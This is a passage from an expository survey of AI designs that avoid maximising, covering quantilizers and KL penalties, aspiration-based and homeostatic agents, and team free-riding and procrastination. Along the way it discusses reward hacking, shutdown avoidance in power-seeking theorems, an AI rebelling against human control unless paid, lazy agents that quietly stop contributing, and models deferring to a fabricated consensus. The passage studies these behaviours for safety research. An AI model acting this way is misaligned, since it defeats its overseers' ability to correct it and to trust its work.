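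Quantilization partly answers the objection that a lazy or easily satisfied agent will build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI notes that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If actions drawn from the trusted distribution delegate the job to a maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. However, software agents now routinely call other models, so delegation would not be rare in a distribution copied from their ordinary behaviour.

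### Many quantilizers at once

The bound applies to one choice. Suppose that the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a million choices. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 100 times that, or 1 in 10,000. Over 1,000 independent choices at this limit, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

The figure is the same for a thousand agents that make one choice each, and rises to 63% if they make ten each. The trusted distribution would have a risk of about 0.1% over a thousand choices and 1% over ten thousand, so the quantilizers' risk is still at most 100 times as high. But a risk that looks negligible for one agent may be unacceptable for a large deployment, so the designer would have to account for the total number of choices when choosing q.

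The comparison fails when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose ten trading agents each buy or sell a share, and the market crashes only if all ten sell. The trusted distribution is a coin toss for each agent, so a crash has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If each agent expects slightly more from selling and uses q = 0.5, the top half of its distribution is "sell", so all ten sell and the crash is certain. Each agent has only doubled its own chance of selling, as its bound allows, but the crash has become 1,024 times as likely. With n agents, this factor can be as large as (1/q)^n, which is a million for three agents with q = 0.01.

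A single planner could avoid this by treating the ten moves as one action and quantilizing over the whole set. The chance of a crash would then be at most 2 in 1,024. That requires someone to control all the agents and judge their combined plans, which is impractical if they belong to competing firms. The same problem arises when one agent acts repeatedly, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers perform poorly.

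### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models already use a relative of the quantilizer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability. The quantity that training maximises is

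expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(π, π₀) = the sum over all answers a of π(a) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

The KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy is zero if they are identical, and grows as the new policy more often gives answers that are rare under the reference policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most ln(100), or about 4.6, because it makes no answer more than 100 times as likely. But a small divergence doesn't imply a similar cap on how much more likely each answer becomes. The formula averages over the new policy's answers, so a huge increase in the probability of an answer that remains rare adds little to the divergence.

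Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can make the penalty useless. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their result applies to heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of a reward above t under the reference policy is 1/t³, so the average reward is 1.5. The new policy behaves the same way most of the time, but with probability 10/t it gives an answer with a reward above t.

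| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In every row, the extreme answers add at least 10 to the average reward, while the divergence falls towards zero. If those rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy gets a high score without being any more useful than the reference. If rewards instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 5,000.

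The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of more than 13 and added less than 0.03 to the average reward, so the exploit wasn't worthwhile.

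Kwa and colleagues proved a more encouraging result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, where weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. However, earlier experiments had found that quality falls when developers optimise too hard against a reward model, which suggests that the errors are not independent. They concluded that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training from human feedback has worked so far.

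Their analysis also applies to satisficers, modelled as agents that pick at random from all actions whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors in measured reward have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true quality, raising the threshold eventually selects almost entirely for error, and the average true quality falls back to what it would be with no threshold. A satisficer with a very high threshold is therefore ineffective as well as potentially dangerous.

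*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced KL with a stricter penalty, the Rényi divergence. It has an adjustable order α, and a higher α penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 18.4 while the KL divergence falls. As α goes to infinity, the Rényi divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer's probability increases, so limiting it is the same as imposing a quantilizer's cap.

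Zhang and colleagues proved that a limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails, though the family excludes tails as heavy as 1/t³. In their experiments, higher-order penalties reduced extreme rewards and kept the reward model's scores closer to true quality than the KL penalty did. They had to create the heavy tails artificially or by attacking the reward model, because common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

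Another option is to correct the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) confirmed that a KL penalty greatly improves results with an ordinary reward model, but reported that the penalty was unnecessary with one trained to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training where a program checks the answers, gives a more limited defence of KL. If the reference policy rarely cheats and the divergence is small, the trained policy's chance of cheating is also small. In the table's second row that chance is 1%, so about ten out of a thousand copies would still be cheating at any time.

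### Aiming for a target range

In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Jobst Heitzig argues that powerful AIs should not optimise any objective, because nobody can specify human welfare precisely enough for them to optimise it safely. His group instead designs aspiration-based agents, which try to make the expected value of some quantity hit a target or fall within a range. Unlike a satisficer, which accepts anything above its threshold, including the maximum, an aspiration-based agent can miss its target by overshooting.

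An agent can hit a target on average by making a weighted random choice between the policy that gives the most and the policy that gives the least. But an AI told to restore the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial temperature could then end up choosing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. To avoid such extremes, Heitzig's group designed a procedure that uses intermediate actions.

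Suppose an agent can walk to a market, take a bus there, or stay at home. If it reaches the market before closing time, it must buy either 3 or 6 apples. Walking always gets it there in time, while the bus does so with probability 2/3. Before acting, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected number of apples for each action. These are 3 and 6 for walking, 2 and 4 for the bus, and both 0 for staying at home.

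Suppose the agent's target is 3 and it takes the bus. The target is halfway along the bus's range of 2 to 4. If the agent reaches the market, it resets the target to halfway along the market's range of 3 to 6, which is 4.5, and tosses a fair coin between buying 3 apples and 6. It reaches the market with probability 2/3, so its average is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. If no single action has a range that contains the target, the agent randomises between one that falls short and one that overshoots. For example, it can achieve a target of 1 by staying at home with probability 2/3 and otherwise walking to buy 3 apples.

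Many plans hit the same target, so the designer can add rules for choosing among them, such as preferring plans that change less of the environment. The procedure guarantees the correct average if the agent's model of the world is accurate and the target is achievable. It doesn't guarantee individual outcomes, and the agent with a target of 3 often gets 0 or 6. It also needs a decision rule that programmers write by hand and keep separate from anything the agent learns. It therefore can't be used in an agent that consists of one large neural network, as most language-model agents essentially do.

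A commenter on Heitzig's agenda objected that the idea of an agent that doesn't optimise anything is incoherent. The commenter argued that some utility function describes any agent with consistent preferences, so it makes more sense to ask which function the agent maximises. Heitzig replied that this is trivially true, since for any program one can define a function that equals 1 when the program does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The program then "maximises" that function, but the function is derived from the behaviour and plays no part in producing it. Heitzig wants to remove processes that search for the highest-scoring action, because such a search will find and exploit any mistake in the score.

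His reply answers the objection as stated, but another commenter argued that the real problem is conflicting goals, since an AI that wanted only a billion paperclips might still eliminate humanity to improve its odds of making them. Heitzig answered that his group's targets include a probability of success well below 100%, so the agent gains nothing by making success more certain. He also accepts that avoiding optimisation is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

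How such agents would fare among maximisers is an open question. Heitzig plans to study mixed populations and look for strategies that would let non-optimising agents jointly punish optimisers and still survive evolutionary competition. Without such strategies, agents that deliberately settle for less would tend to lose resources to those that do not.

### Set points

Living bodies keep many quantities near a fixed level, a process known as homeostasis. A designer can copy this with a utility function such as

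U = −(x − s)²

where x is the current level and s is the set point. Utility falls on both sides of s, so more is eventually worse. With several quantities, the squares make the agent attend to the one furthest from its set point. If food is 4 units short and water 1 unit short, one more unit of food improves utility by 16 − 9 = 7 and one more unit of water by only 1.

An agent with this utility is still a maximiser and may take extreme measures to hold x at s, but it has no use for unlimited amounts of anything. When two such agents share an environment, however, they can both end up using all their power even if their targets are moderate. Suppose a room stays at 20°C if left alone. One agent heats it with a target of 22°C, another cools it with a target of 18°C, and each can change the temperature by up to 10 degrees. The heater adds 2 degrees, the cooler responds by removing 4, the heater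 increases to 6, and so on until both run at full power. The room is then at 20°C, as it would be with both switched off.

Language models can also fail to keep to a set point when they act alone. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) gave language models long-running text tasks in which they had to keep quantities near a target or balance several objectives. The models often did well at first, and in some runs until the end. In others they began to maximise a single quantity without limit, ignored its target and the other objectives, and usually did not recover. The early success suggests that they understood the task, and it means a short test could easily miss the problem. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that describing a set point in a prompt doesn't give a model a homeostatic objective.

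### Power-seeking without maximising

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a general reason to doubt that weaker decision rules are enough for safety. They call a rule retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the utilities of the outcomes, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that retargetable rules tend to choose the larger set under most parameter settings. Power and survival keep more outcomes within reach, so such rules tend to favour them. This applies to satisficers as well as maximisers.

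In a small example, a satisficer is as likely as a maximiser to avoid shutdown. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. The four outcomes have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and there are 24 possible orders. A maximiser stays on in 18 of them, or 75%. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the two outcomes with a utility of at least 3. In 12 of the orders, shutdown is unacceptable and the satisficer always stays on. In the other 12, shutdown is one of the two acceptable outcomes and it stays on half the time. Averaged over all 24 orders, its chance of staying on is also 75%.

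An agent that ignored utility and picked one of the four outcomes at random would also stay on 75% of the time. So "tending towards power" in this sense can mean only that most of the options involve power, and doesn't imply that the agent would resist losing those options. The result also counts every parameter setting equally, but training doesn't sample all possible goals evenly. Developers who train an agent to accept shutdown are aiming for one of the less common settings, and the theorem doesn't show how likely they are to succeed.

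The result also depends on the rule distinguishing outcomes only by their utility, which a designer can change. If the satisficer accepts shutdown whenever shutdown meets the threshold, it stays on in 12 of the 24 orders, or 50%. If the threshold is also lowered to 2, it stays on in 6, or 25%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 whose trusted distribution accepts shutdown 99% of the time stays on at most 10% of the time, whatever the utilities are. In these cases the safety comes from the tie-breaking rule, the low threshold or the trusted distribution, not from merely declining to maximise.

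### Paying an AI to be satisfied

The designs described so far change how an agent chooses. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes leaving the agent as it is and giving it what it wants when that takes few resources. For example, training might leave an AI with an unintended desire for high scores. If the developer withholds them, the AI has a reason to cheat or rebel, yet granting them might only require recording a number. Redwood Research compares such desires to hunger, which good people also feel but which can drive almost anyone to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

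To find the right reward, the developer offers the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble with a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. The developer adjusts the guaranteed reward until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two, then gives it that reward for every task unless it is caught undermining human control. The developer can add a small bonus for good work.

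Suppose the AI's favourite inexpensive outcome is worth 1 to it and being caught is worth 0. If it gets 0.2 from cooperating, it gains by rebelling when its chance of success is above 20%. If the developer raises the payment to 0.99, the AI gains by rebelling only when that chance is above 99%. This assumes the AI is sure the payments will continue. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will, the threshold falls to 49.5%, so the developer's record of keeping promises matters a great deal.

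The payments don't satisfy an AI that wants lasting power, and could make it more dangerous. If 90% of an AI's unintended motivation is a desire for scores and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the desire for scores leaves power as its main unintended motive, although the AI would still not want to lose its payments. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to have reasonable confidence that ambitious motives are absent, which is harder to establish than what payment an AI would accept. Redwood also doesn't expect the method to restrain AIs that are vastly more powerful than people.

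A satisfied AI might also become lazier. A model may keep working after its code has failed the tests ten times because it is pursuing a reward, and one that expects the reward anyway might stop sooner. Further training could restore the effort, but it might also teach the AI to want more than the developer can easily provide. But an AI that no longer pursues a higher score has less reason to cheat on work that people find hard to check, such as safety research, so satisfying it could improve that work.

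The proposal has been tested only in a very small trial. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6 a history question and offered it either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. Claude generally denied having preferences of this kind. It reluctantly chose the donation in one of two attempts and declined to choose in the other. The author donated the money anyway. At $55 a task, a million tasks would cost $55 million, so using the method with large groups of agents depends on finding preferences that cost as little to satisfy as recording a score.

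## Laziness in a team: delay and free-riding

An agent that dislikes effort may do even less when somebody else could do the work. Economists call the temptation to slack at others' expense moral hazard, and the standard analysis for teams is Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Border's notes on that paper, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), describe a team in which each member chooses how hard to work and the others see only the total output, so nobody can pay members according to what each one did.

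In a simple version, n agents each produce one unit of output per unit of effort and share the total equally. If e_i is agent i's effort, its payoff is

π_i = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n) / n − c × e_i² / 2

The last term is an effort cost that grows with the square of effort. At effort e_i, a little more work costs the agent c × e_i per unit and brings it 1/n, its share of the extra output. The agent stops where the two are equal:

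e_i = 1 / (n × c)

An extra unit of effort is worth 1 to the team but only 1/n to the agent who makes it, so all the agents would be better off if each worked at 1/c. With four agents and c = 1, the best effort is 1, but each agent chooses 0.25.

| What the four agents do | Total output | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All work at 1 | 4 | 0.50 each |
| Three work at 1, one at 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.31 to each worker, 0.78 to the slacker |
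| All work at 0.25 | 1 | 0.22 each |

Total output in equilibrium is n × 1/(n × c) = 1/c, so a team of any size produces exactly what one agent would produce if it kept everything it made. A team of four gets 44% of its maximum possible payoff, a team of ten gets 19%, and a team of a hundred gets 2%.

Agents work less in larger teams. An agent in a team of four works as little as a lone agent with four times its effort cost, so a designer who chose c by testing one agent alone would find it much lazier in a group. A positive altruism weight would counteract this, because the agent would count part of its teammates' shares as well as its own.

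### Why no way of sharing the output works

Unequal shares don't solve the problem. Holmström proved that if agents care only about their average payoff and their effort, no rule that always pays out exactly the team's output can make the best efforts a Nash equilibrium. The reason is easiest to see for rules that change smoothly with output. An agent chooses the best effort only if its pay rises by 1 for each extra unit the team produces. With four agents, the rule would have to pay out 4 for each extra unit, but only 1 is available.

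The solution is to let an outsider keep the money when the team falls short. Suppose each agent gets 1 if total output reaches 4, and nothing otherwise. If the other three work at 1, the fourth gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by doing the same and at most 0 by doing less. The best effort levels are now an equilibrium, but so is everyone doing nothing, because an agent working alone would have to produce all 4 units, at a cost of 8, to earn 1. The outsider also profits when the team fails. If output is 3.9, the outsider keeps all of it, so it could pay one agent 2 to work slightly less and still keep 1.9.

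Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found an exception for agents that dislike risk. A "massacre" contract punishes all but one randomly chosen agent when output is low. The spared agent can collect what the others lose, so nothing leaves the team. But the risk would not deter an agent trained to maximise its average reward. If four agents produce an output of 3.25, a one-in-four chance of receiving all of it is worth 0.81 on average, the same as an equal share.

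Developers who train AI agents have an easier remedy. They can give every agent the team's whole output as its reward, because rewards in training are only numbers and don't have to add up to the team's output. Each agent then gains 1 from an extra unit of output and chooses an effort of 1/c. Holmström's limit applies again if the agents divide something scarce, such as money or computing time.

### Waiting until the last moment

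Holmström's agents choose how much to work but not when. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) studies the timing of work using "labour games", in which a team must complete a number of units of labour before a deadline. At each step, every agent either does one unit and incurs a small labour penalty, or idles. If the job is unfinished at the deadline, every agent incurs a larger failure penalty. The agents cannot communicate, but they can see how much work remains and who has been doing it. An agent's labour capacity is its failure penalty divided by its labour penalty, the most units it would do to avoid failure.

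For example, an agent that loses 1 for each unit of labour and 5 if the job fails has a capacity of 5. If the job needs 3 units and the deadline is 10 steps away, the agent will do it alone if necessary, because losing 3 is better than losing 5. But it has no need to start until three steps remain, so it idles for 7 steps and works for the last 3. If another agent does one unit in the meantime, the first agent idles for 8 steps and loses only 2. If the job needed 6 units, the agent would never start, because it would lose more by doing the work than by letting the job fail.

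Schiavone and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that doesn't know the other agents' incentives. Labour is equally burdensome at every step, so the agent loses nothing by waiting, and waiting gives others more time to do the work. A capable agent therefore delays until further delay would make the job fail. The team uses all the time available, however long the deadline, and never starts if there is no deadline.

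Such a team has no margin for error. The model assumes every attempt at a unit of labour succeeds. If each attempt had a 10% chance of failing, an agent that left itself exactly three steps for a three-unit job would meet the deadline only 73% of the time. An agent that accounted for this risk would start sooner, but one that had never had an attempt fail in training would have no reason to.

A designer could reduce the delay by penalizing it. If the agent in the example lost 0.1 for every step the job remained unfinished, it would wait only if it estimated roughly a 10% or greater chance per step of receiving a unit of help, which would save it 1.

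### Commitment and the agents that never start

When several agents could each do the whole job, an agent that does the first unit of labour signals that it is willing to finish, since its effort would otherwise be wasted. The others can then expect it to continue. Schiavone and colleagues call this commitment.

Suppose two agents with a capacity of 12 have 12 steps for a job of 10 units. Both idle for two steps. With 10 steps left, each does one unit, because neither can count on the other. Eight units remain, and each agent now knows it has a partner. Both idle for another five steps and then work for the last four. They share the job equally and finish it at the deadline.

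An agent whose capacity is smaller than the job contributes nothing. If it started first, it would waste its effort unless others joined in, and once a capable agent has started, the job can be done without its help. Capacity is a ratio of penalties, so an agent has a low capacity if it is lazy or if its penalty for failure is small. Capacity does not measure skill, although Schiavone and colleagues describe such agents as less capable.

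Four agents with a capacity of 6 each could share a job of 10 units. Each would do two or three units and be better off than if the job failed. But no agent is willing to do all 10 alone, so none starts, and all four incur the failure penalty.

Laziness has a much more abrupt effect here than in Holmström's team, where effort declines smoothly as its cost rises. If labour costs 1 and failure costs 12, agents will finish a job of 10 units. If labour costs 1.3, their capacity drops to about 9 units and the whole team stays idle, however many agents it has. A designer who raised the effort cost gradually might see no change in finished work until it fell to zero.

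Schiavone and colleagues propose making the agents optimistic. An optimistic agent assumes that enough others will join in, so it does a first unit of work and continues only if they do. Four optimistic agents with a capacity of 6 would finish the job of 10 units. A designer can achieve something similar by reducing the penalty for each agent's first unit. Optimistic agents sometimes waste their first unit, and they still leave the work as late as they can.

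Schiavone and colleagues tested these predictions on teams of four agents, each trained separately with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The jobs needed 10 to 12 units of work, and the time limit was two to four steps longer than one agent would need. Two agents had a capacity of 12, one had 6 and one had 2. Over about 10,000 games, the teams learned to finish at the deadline and rarely failed. The two agents with a capacity of 12 each did about half the work. The other two did less than one unit per game on average and earned higher payoffs than the high-capacity agents.

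With a 90% discount on the first unit of work, the two low-capacity agents each did about one unit per game. The average payoff rose, though part of the gain may come from the discount itself. In another version, every agent could see the others' labour penalties. The agent with a capacity of 6 then did a significant share of the work and payoffs became more equal, but the team failed more often. Schiavone and colleagues suspect that this information led each agent to wait for another to give in and do the work.

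The experiments fit the theory, but they do not cleanly test how strangers behave. Each agent played with the same three partners throughout training, so it could learn their habits without seeing their penalties.

### Laziness that nobody intended

In both models, agents slack because effort carries a penalty. But trained agents can stop contributing even when there is no such penalty and every agent receives the full team reward. Researchers in cooperative reinforcement learning, which trains a team on a shared score, call this the lazy-agent problem.

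Sunehag and colleagues described the lazy agent problem in 2018 in work on value decomposition. One agent learns something useful first. When its partner explores, the team's score falls, so the partner learns to do nothing. For example, two football players might each receive a reward for every goal their team scores. One scores with half of its shots and the other with a tenth. Each shot the weaker player takes in place of the stronger one lowers the team's score by 0.4 goals on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs.

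Value decomposition is a way of giving each agent credit for its own part. The training program learns a value for each agent's actions, with the constraint that these values add up to the team's total:

team value = Q_1(agent 1's action) + Q_2(agent 2's action)

Each agent then chooses the action with the highest value in its own term. Other researchers have compared the team's score with an estimate of the score if one agent had acted differently.

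Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which two language-model agents solve mathematics problems together. A "meta-thinking" agent plans the solution and checks progress, while a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps. They take turns, and training rewards both for a correct final answer. Both are the same model with different instructions, so they have no conflict of interest. The reasoning agent nevertheless often sent blank replies or repeated what its partner had written. Zhang and colleagues had expected turn-taking to discourage such laziness, since a useless reply leaves the partner with less to work with.

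In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es and calculated 2,520. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply, then gave 2,520 as the final answer. After Zhang and colleagues changed the training, the meta-thinking agent prompted the reasoning agent to identify the repeated letters, and the reasoning agent found both pairs and got the right answer, 1,260.

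Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the model's attention to one message and calculating how much its predictions for the next message changed, using KL divergence. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at the start of ReMA training, then fell almost to zero, while its partner's grew.

The table gives the pair's scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Version of the pair | MATH500 score |
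|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA and told not to give trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems and could easily be chance. This makes the result more worrying for oversight, because the score barely changed even though one of the two agents had almost stopped contributing. A developer who added a second agent to check the first could end up with no check at all and not notice. The prompt against trivial replies reduced the gap in influence but did not eliminate it.

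### Why training favoured short exchanges

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to how the training formula corrects for conversation length. Training makes the choices in successful conversations more likely and those in unsuccessful ones less likely. The formula divides each turn's adjustment by the number of turns, T, so that long conversations don't dominate.

Two conversations can begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in 2 turns and the other in 6. If their turns would otherwise count equally, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one. Training therefore pushes the model three times as hard towards the choice that led to the short conversation. Blank replies tend to occur in short conversations, so training can reinforce them even though they add nothing.

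The explanation works only for successful conversations. Zhang and colleagues also claim that short failed conversations receive a lighter penalty than long ones. Their formula implies the opposite, because the same weights push the model away from a 2-turn failure three times as hard as from a 6-turn failure. The net effect depends on the mix of successes and failures.

They do have other evidence. During the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies were consistently shorter than the rest. Putting the division by T back into their finished method lowered scores on all four benchmarks they checked. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the score dropped from 62.5% to 55%. But these comparisons measure accuracy, and the benchmarks are small.

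Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it, so Zhang and colleagues also rewarded each message for its influence. They compare how probable the next message is with the current one visible and with it hidden. They then average the result over similar messages from other attempts, so that it depends on the idea more than on the wording. A further reward encourages the reasoning agent to discard its earlier replies and start again when they have led it astray. With each part on a common scale, the signal for a message is

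correctness of the final answer + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart reward

This gives each agent an individual signal, which the members of Holmström's team lack. A misleading message can also influence what follows, but the small weight on influence limits the incentive to mislead, because the correct answer still matters most. When Zhang and colleagues instead used a separate reward model to grade every turn, training collapsed after about 30 steps. They think the agents had learned to exploit the reward model.

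The method raised the influence of both agents. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the pair averaged 58.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent trained alone. ReMA, the original two-agent system, had therefore performed worse than a single agent. The ranking was the same for models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. All three models are small by current standards, and the tests cover only mathematics.

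### Loafing when others seem to agree

People tend to put in less effort as their group grows, which psychologists call social loafing. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) looked for a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model worked alone, and the "other agents" existed only as statements in its prompt. Shehata and Li did not train the models as a team.

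The task was to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered among irrelevant log entries. Every prompt also contained a wrong code, presented as an unverified first guess. The control prompts mentioned no other agents. A second set named one AI auditor that would check the answer. The rest named two, three or five auditors and claimed that they had already all agreed on the wrong code. Shehata and Li placed the task in 300 background texts from three benchmarks, GAIA, SWE-bench and MultiChallenge, and varied the auditors' names and order. They tested three models on 25 arrangements for each text, for a total of 22,500 runs.

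The table shows how often each model gave the correct code and did not adopt the wrong one.

| Model and background text | No auditors | One auditor, no consensus | Two auditors who agree | Five auditors who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude, MultiChallenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemini, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
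| Gemini, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini, MultiChallenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, MultiChallenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |

The wrong code was in every prompt, so its presence alone cannot explain the drop. GPT-5.4 and Gemini could usually do the task, and mostly went wrong only after reading that others had agreed on a different answer. Claude's results hardly changed, so susceptibility differs between models. A single auditor caused trouble only for GPT-5.4 on the MultiChallenge texts.

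In five of the six combinations involving GPT-5.4 or Gemini, accuracy was lowest with two auditors and partly recovered with more. This pattern fits social loafing poorly, since loafing should increase with group size. The identity and order of the auditors also affected accuracy. In one case, reversing the order of two names raised it from 37% to 61%. On the GAIA texts, Gemini scored 64% when all five auditors were also Gemini and 80% when all five were GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did worse with GPT-5.4 auditors on SWE-bench but better with them on GAIA, so there is no simple rule about which auditors exert the most pressure.

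Shehata and Li call it loafing when a model adopts the wrong code, but that doesn't measure how much effort the model made. With two auditors on the SWE-bench texts, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong code in 74% of runs. Its written reasoning still scored 3.4 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts, which suggests it often did much of the work and then deferred to the supposed consensus. The results on MultiChallenge look more like loafing. With one auditor, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong code in only 7% of runs but gave an acceptable answer in 25%. In most of the other runs, it neither completed the task nor endorsed anyone else's answer.

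Simulating the peers isolates the effect of a claimed consensus, whereas real agents would phrase their messages differently every time and some would offer reasons. Shehata and Li point out that messages from real agents also reach a model as text in its prompt, so the input has the same form. Their results are good evidence that a false claim of agreement can override a correct answer, and someone could exploit this by inventing a consensus.

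The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of auditors from the effect of what they say, because moving from one auditor to two also adds the claim that they agree. A single auditor who endorsed the wrong code, or five who expressed no view, would have helped to distinguish the two effects. The experiment also had no condition in which the auditors agreed on the right code, where deferring to them would save effort without harming accuracy.

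Tests with invented auditors also can't show whether real ones are worth having. Shehata and Li argue that a review stage with three or five auditors can reduce accuracy more than the single auditor it replaces. But their auditors never checked anything, and the consensus attributed to the auditors was always wrong. Real auditors would sometimes catch mistakes, and the value of adding one depends on how often it catches them compared with how often it misleads the agent. To find out whether an agent works less because others are sharing the job, researchers would need to give it real partners and measure what each one contributes, as Zhang and colleagues did with their pair of agents.

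## Selfishness and concern for others as weights on payoffs

An agent in a team works too little because it counts only its own share of what it produces. One remedy is to make it count the others' payoffs as well. Leaving effort aside for the moment, its utility becomes

U_i = π_i + w × (the sum of the other agents' payoffs)

The weight w runs from spite (below 0) through selfishness (0) to equal concern for everyone (1).

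The table applies four weights to the prisoner's dilemma. The column for w = 0 shows the original payoffs.

| Own move, other's move | w = −1 | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | −5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation is stable when 3 + 3w is at least 5, so w must be at least 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the agent prefers to cooperate when w is above 1/4. If w is above 2/3, cooperating is therefore best whatever the other player does.

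When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, the outcome is lopsided. With w = 0.5, for example, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Two equally caring agents can therefore settle into a pattern where one gets 5 every time, the other gets 0, and neither wants to change. Their combined payoff of 5 is still better than the 2 they would get from mutual defection.

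In the public goods game with ten players and a tripled pot, giving one unit costs the giver 0.7 and brings the other nine 2.7 in total. Giving is worthwhile when 2.7w is at least 0.7, so the threshold is about 0.26. For n players and a multiplier of m, it is

w = (n − m) / (m × (n − 1))

With a hundred players and the same multiplier it rises to 0.33, and it never passes 1/3 however large the group.

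This threshold looks low because w applies to each of the other players separately. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) instead uses a single weight that the agent divides among all the others. On that scale, the threshold is 2.3 for ten players and 32 for a hundred. A designer who copied a weight of 1 from the first formula to the second would turn an agent that gives everything into one that gives nothing.

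### How much selfishness a game can tolerate

The same thresholds can describe a game instead of an agent. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add α times the group's total payoff to each player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is also a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating against a cooperator is then worth 3 + 6α and defecting is worth 5 + 5α, so the level is 2. A shortcut is to take a player's gain from deviating from the best outcome and divide it by the group's loss. Here the gain is 2 and the loss is 1.

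The total includes the player's own payoff, so the player counts its own points 1 + α times and everyone else's α times. The matching altruism weight is therefore w = α / (1 + α), which gives 2/3 again. For the public goods game, the level is 0.7/2 = 0.35, or w = 0.26.

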